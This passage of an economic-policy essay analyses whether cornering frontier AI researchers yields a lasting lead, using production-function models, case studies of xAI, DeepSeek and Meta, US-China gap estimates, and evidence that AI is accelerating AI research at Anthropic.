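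Most of the harm from hiring professors away from universities probably falls on the country where those universities are. Suppose American universities award 100 fewer AI doctorates because professors leave. According to the White House report, nearly half of the people who earn AI doctorates at American universities are not American citizens. If 50 of the lost graduates would have been foreigners, and 80 percent of those would have stayed, the United States loses 90 researchers and other countries together lose 10. Hiring professors from Stanford does not reduce teaching at Tsinghua. To slow China's training, an American buyer would have to hire professors in Beijing, where the government can stop some of them from leaving.

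The trade-off is different for a company. A lab that hires a fifth of American graduates bears a fifth of the shortage, and its competitors bear the rest. It would also benefit from fewer start-ups. A company could therefore gain an advantage over its domestic rivals in a way that weakens its own country against China.

Students in Beijing or Seoul still have plenty of published research to learn from, though they lose some when researchers move to industry. Researchers who move permanently from universities to industry write 65 percent fewer papers a year, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that moves to top firms reduce the number of public AI papers by about 1,000 a year. That is about a sixth of the number NeurIPS alone accepted in 2025, though some of the missing papers might have been unusually good.

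### How long a buyer would have

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 2,000 researchers matter and one buyer hires them all. Suppose also that the number of researchers who matter grows by 20 percent a year, as China's AI workforce has. If the buyer keeps everyone but hires no one else, it would have 83 percent of them after one year, 58 percent after three and 40 percent after five. After three years, almost 1,500 would work elsewhere. To prevent that, the buyer would have to hire 400 people in the first year, 480 in the second and 576 in the third, and keep paying everyone it already had.

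The top group may grow more slowly than the field, since the best judgement probably comes from working on several large models. But rivals that lose a team need only a good enough replacement. Doctoral students close to graduating and junior staff at other labs could probably make up most of that team in two to four years, given enough compute. That is a guess, based on the three or four years that He, Jumper and Yang needed after their doctorates.

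A nearly complete corner would last longer, because few experienced researchers would be left to teach newcomers. The newcomers would have to learn from papers, open-weight models and their own failed experiments, which might take five years or more. No buyer has come close to a corner that complete, and one that tried would also have to hire the researchers in China.

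## Whether a lead in researchers becomes a lasting lead in AI

A country or company that gathered most of the world's frontier AI researchers, and kept them for years, would still need compute to turn their work into better AI systems. Its lead would last only if it produced new results at least as fast as rivals could copy them.

### Researchers without compute

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. One common type has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers (L) and compute (K) have equal weights, research output is

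(0.5 × L^r + 0.5 × K^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

A lab that starts with one unit each of researchers (L) and compute (K) has an output of 1. If σ is 0.5, output is 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/K). Doubling the researchers while compute stays at 1 gives 1/(0.25 + 0.5), or 1.33. Output never rises above 2 no matter how many researchers the lab hires, because the compute term stays at 0.5. If σ is 1, output is the square root of L × K. Doubling the researchers then gives 1.41, and hiring more can raise output without limit. The last column of the table uses a σ of 2.58, the highest published estimate discussed below.

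| Researchers (compute fixed at 1) | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.61 |
| No limit | 2.00 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

When the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute (σ) is low, hiring more researchers raises a lab's output less, but taking them from a rival hurts the rival more. Suppose two identical labs each have one unit of researchers and one of compute, and the first hires nine-tenths of the second's researchers. If σ is 0.5, the first lab's output rises to 1.31 and the second's falls to 0.18, a ratio of about seven to one. The ratio is a little over four to one if σ is 1, and about three to one if σ is 2.58. The second lab's chips would sit mostly idle until it replaced the researchers.

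The formula also treats all researchers as alike, but a star with unusually good research taste may do more than add labour. In Epoch AI's example, the star gets three insights from ten large experiments, while a very good researcher gets two. This is much like giving the lab 50 percent more compute, which would raise the ceiling from 2 to 3 at an elasticity of 0.5.

### Why estimates of the elasticity disagree

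*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If labs use far more compute per person when it becomes cheaper relative to wages, the two are probably easy to substitute. Compute did become much cheaper relative to wages, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58.

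A second version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current AI models. Those experiments became more expensive as AI models grew, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in the paper's mathematical model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab also runs more large experiments.

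Whether a lead in researchers becomes a lasting lead in AI depends on how well small experiments predict the behavior of large models. Clever researchers can save a lot of compute if the predictions are good, but otherwise they have to wait for time on large computing clusters.

The data can't settle this. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a lab can run, but the second version requires data on that number. They acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong". Epoch AI later estimated that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10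 percent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of the assumed one to three.

Work from 2026 mostly assumes an elasticity instead of measuring one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Tadepalli, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), uses a formula with an elasticity of 1, in which doubling research labour raises output by 46 percent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 0.7, which would make the gain 62 percent. That weight comes from labour's share of research spending in general, and is probably too high for a frontier lab, which spends so much on chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity below 1 between different research tasks, rather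 than between people and compute.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the people, twice the compute, or both. No lab seems to have published results from either approach. An elasticity below 1 seems the better guess for a lab that hires many people quickly, because the lab can't redesign all its experiments or get more chips at short notice.

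How much a lab gains from a good idea may also depend on its compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and others that better methods cut the compute needed for the first stage of training 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over three years, those gains compound to 3.4-fold and almost 16-fold, respectively. Top researchers at a lab with few chips might therefore invent methods that mostly help labs with more.

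### How long a lead lasts

A simple model helps separate the size of a lead from how long it lasts. Suppose the leader's own progress adds *a* units of capability to its lead each month, while rivals close a fraction *d* of the gap by copying, hiring and rediscovering methods. The lead stops growing at a/d, where the monthly gain equals the amount rivals close.

For example, if *a* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, a gap that starts at zero reaches 3.6 units after a year and eventually settles at 5. If the leader then loses its advantage, perhaps because its best researchers leave, the gap shrinks by a tenth each month and halves in about seven months.

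If the leader hires enough people to double its monthly gain, the gap settles at 10 but still halves in about seven months once the advantage ends. If the leader instead uses secrecy to halve the rate at which rivals catch up, the gap also settles at 10 but takes over 13 months to halve. Both methods enlarge the lead, but only secrecy makes it last longer. Cornering the top researchers could increase the leader's monthly gain and also slow rivals' catching up, since rivals with few researchers would be worse at copying.

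We can't tell from a steady gap which kind of lead it is. A gap of 5 could come from a gain of 0.5 and absorption of 10 percent, or from a gain of 0.1 and absorption of 2 percent. In the second case, the lead would take almost three years to halve. Labs that started far behind are better evidence.

### Three labs that came from behind

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives scores for some models from 2025 and estimates of the computing operations used to train them. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

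| Model | Released | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 | 139.3 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | February 2025 | 350 | 138.7 |
| OpenAI's o3 | April 2025 | unknown | 146.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | unknown | 134.9 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | unknown | 144.6 |

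xAI started in 2023 with twelve founders, including Elon Musk. In 2024 it built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in about four months, and then doubled it. By July 2025 its Grok 4 scored slightly higher than o3, though the margins of error overlap. So a new company with a lot of money reached the frontier in a little over two years. Keeping the original team was another matter. Half of the founders had left by February 2026.

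DeepSeek, which also started in 2023, came close with far less compute. Its R1 model scored about the same as Grok 3, which used almost 90 times as much. Around 200 people appear on the R1 paper. But DeepSeek had an unusual head start because it grew out of a hedge fund that already owned thousands of AI chips. It also did not keep pace, and its V3.2 model was more than 9 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out two weeks earlier.

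Even R1 was further behind than it looked, because OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, a month before R1 came out, but did not release it until April 2025.

Meta's hiring campaign in the summer of 2025 is the closest thing to a test of whether a company can buy a lead in AI by hiring researchers. The team it assembled had 44 people, according to a leaked list, and worked alongside a much larger existing AI staff. Meta's capital spending that year was about $72 billion, much of it on data centres. The rebuilt lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about ten months after the campaign began. The model came close to the best models of the time but did not overtake them.

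Meta said its new team's methods could match Llama 4 Maverick, a model it had released a year earlier, with less than a tenth of the compute. Estimates of how fast the whole field improves its use of compute range from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so Meta may have improved no faster than everyone else. Catching up was valuable for a company that had been falling behind, but it is weak evidence that the same people would have given a leading company a lasting advantage.

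These examples are mostly successes, and many AI companies never reached the frontier. Mistral, another start-up from 2023, had founders from DeepMind and Meta but much less money than xAI. Its model from May 2025 scored almost 12 points below o3. Talent also seems to matter among the rich labs. If Epoch AI's rough compute estimates are right, GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth as much training compute.

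### The gap between American and Chinese models

From 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months, and by seven on average, according to Epoch AI. It also found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been about four months, or 8 points on its index, behind the best closed ones.

Other measures give the gap as a percentage, which is much harder to interpret. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7 percent in April. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported around 3 percent in October. These figures come from different tests, so the rise from April to May doesn't mean Chinese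 models got worse. A small percentage can also represent a real lag. On Epoch AI's index, a gap of 8 points out of about 150 is only 5 percent, but it took four months to close.

The newest reports differ on how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) says that the Chinese model matched one American closed model within 93 days. It still trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warns that export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation could widen the lag to nine months. A lag of three to nine months seems a reasonable estimate for now.

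That is a short lead considering how much more American investors have spent. According to The Next Web, private AI investment in the latest year was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. The comparison leaves out Chinese government money and much of what large companies spend from their own profits, so the true ratio is smaller. Even so, if such an advantage produces a lead of only months, Chinese labs must be adopting American advances quickly or making many of their own.

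China also has many labs that could take over if one fell behind. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose and ran those tests itself, so the results probably overstate its model's abilities. But an American lab that hired away all of DeepSeek's researchers would still have to compete with Moonshot.

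### Elite inventors or many engineers

A lead in models might also matter less to a country than it seems. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, more by spreading it through the whole economy than by inventing it first. Spreading it takes many competent engineers to adapt it to farms, factories and offices.

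Ding's best example is the late nineteenth century. Germany led the world in chemistry, and many of the period's great inventions came from Europe, yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the country training many mechanical engineers and spreading standardised machine tools across its industries. On this view, a country that cornered 2,000 frontier researchers but had too few ordinary engineers could, like Germany, lead in research without becoming the leading economy.

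How companies use AI now offers some support for this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Businesses already have access to very capable models, so something else must be limiting AI's effect.

But Ding's theory rests on a few cases, and in those cases the technology took decades to spread. It concerns economic power, so it applies little to weapons or cyberattacks, which a small group can build and use without retraining a workforce. Companies might also use AI to do much of the work of adopting it. If an AI agent can redesign a factory's software, the factory needs fewer engineers than one switching from steam to electricity did.

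### The case that a short lead is enough

The main reply to Ding is that AI could speed up AI research. The leader would use its models to build better ones, then use those to build even better ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage" this way.

The model of the gap can include the faster research that better AI gives the leader. Suppose this raises the leader's monthly gain by *b* times the gap. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the gap settles at a/(d − b). With *b* at 0.05 and the other numbers as before, that is 10 units instead of 5. If *b* is larger than *d*, the gap never settles. With *b* at 0.12, it eventually grows by about 2 percent a month, even if the original advantage disappears.

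However, rivals also use AI. Suppose a lab's progress doubles in speed once its models are good enough, and a rival reaches that point seven months after the leader. The gap in capability grows during those seven months, then stops growing when the rival speeds up too. The rival is still seven months behind, but the gap is twice as large as before because each month now brings twice as much progress.

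Whether a seven-month lead is decisive depends on how much progress speeds up. At double speed, seven months is worth 14 months of progress at the earlier pace. At ten times the speed, it is worth almost six years. The leader would also have to use those months to do something rivals could not undo. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building one.

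Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or compute. In their model, this requires each additional point on Epoch AI's index to raise research effort by at least 15 percent. They compare this with Anthropic's own figures. The index score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9 percent per point. To reach 15 percent, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

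Nine percent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because staff time is only one input. In Tadepalli's formula, if compute stays the same, making researchers four times as productive only doubles research output, which works out to about 5 percent a point.

But the recent rate could be higher than the average. If productivity had doubled over just the last four of those 16 points, the rate over those four would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

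### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal test results, data on compute and staffing, and about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. It saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

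The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the tests, and the speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence, but Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could learn something from it.

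Tadepalli disputes the 80 percent figure. A lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that compute also speeds up research. Counting it separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The objection is persuasive about how to divide the credit, and it matters for anyone trying to copy Anthropic, because a rival with equally good AI but no extra compute would gain much less from the AI.

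Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it, but Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

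The acceleration is much easier to see in models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The gap with China is also harder to see from public models. If American labs now wait longer to release their best models, a four-month lag between released models could be much longer between the models that researchers use.

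### How much research labs hand to AI

No lab publishes the share of its research that AI does. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, and it may still have been small in July.

AI is clearly good at the parts of research that a computer can check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure models by how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the models complete half the time. In METR's original data, that length doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year. The November update showed that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

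Judgement is improving less evenly. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But when Anthropic compared its models' decisions during AI research with those of its own researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for 2025 models.

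These results may be compatible. Choosing the next step in a project that someone else has set up is easier than thinking of a project worth doing. Frontier researchers are paid partly to think of such projects, and so far there is only weak evidence that AI can.

### What becomes scarce

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of skilled work. If AI takes over 80 of those hours, one expert can complete five projects in the time one used to take. If AI takes over 95, the expert can complete 20, and if it takes over all 100, the lab doesn't need the expert. Automation could therefore make a few people extremely valuable for a while and then suddenly replaceable.

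The first part of this fits Epoch AI's prediction that agents will make top researchers more valuable. But five times as many projects also need more experiments. The table shows how the value of hiring one more researcher changes in the production function from the start of this section if AI makes every researcher five times as productive.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute stays the same | falls by 44% | rises 2.2-fold |
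| Compute also rises fivefold | rises fivefold | rises fivefold |

If compute is a tight enough bottleneck, each additional researcher becomes less valuable as researchers grow more productive, because the lab already has more ideas than it can test. Only labs that can expand their compute as fast as productivity rises are sure to want more experts. Bidding for top researchers would then be limited to the few companies with the most chips. That makes it more plausible that one of them could corner the talent, but also makes doing so less useful, since progress would depend mostly on chips.

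Unreleased models would matter too. A lab can run as many copies of its own model as it has chips for, while a rival without the model can't run any. If the model makes its users twice as productive, a researcher who leaves for a lab without anything similar becomes half as productive on the first day. An unreleased model could then keep researchers from leaving, in the way that the equipment keeps Hart and Moore's entrepreneur from leaving.

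Unlike researchers, AI models can't quit or ask for higher pay, but they can be copied. A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once. The thief would still need enough chips to run it, and governments can restrict chip sales far more easily than they can stop people from changing jobs.
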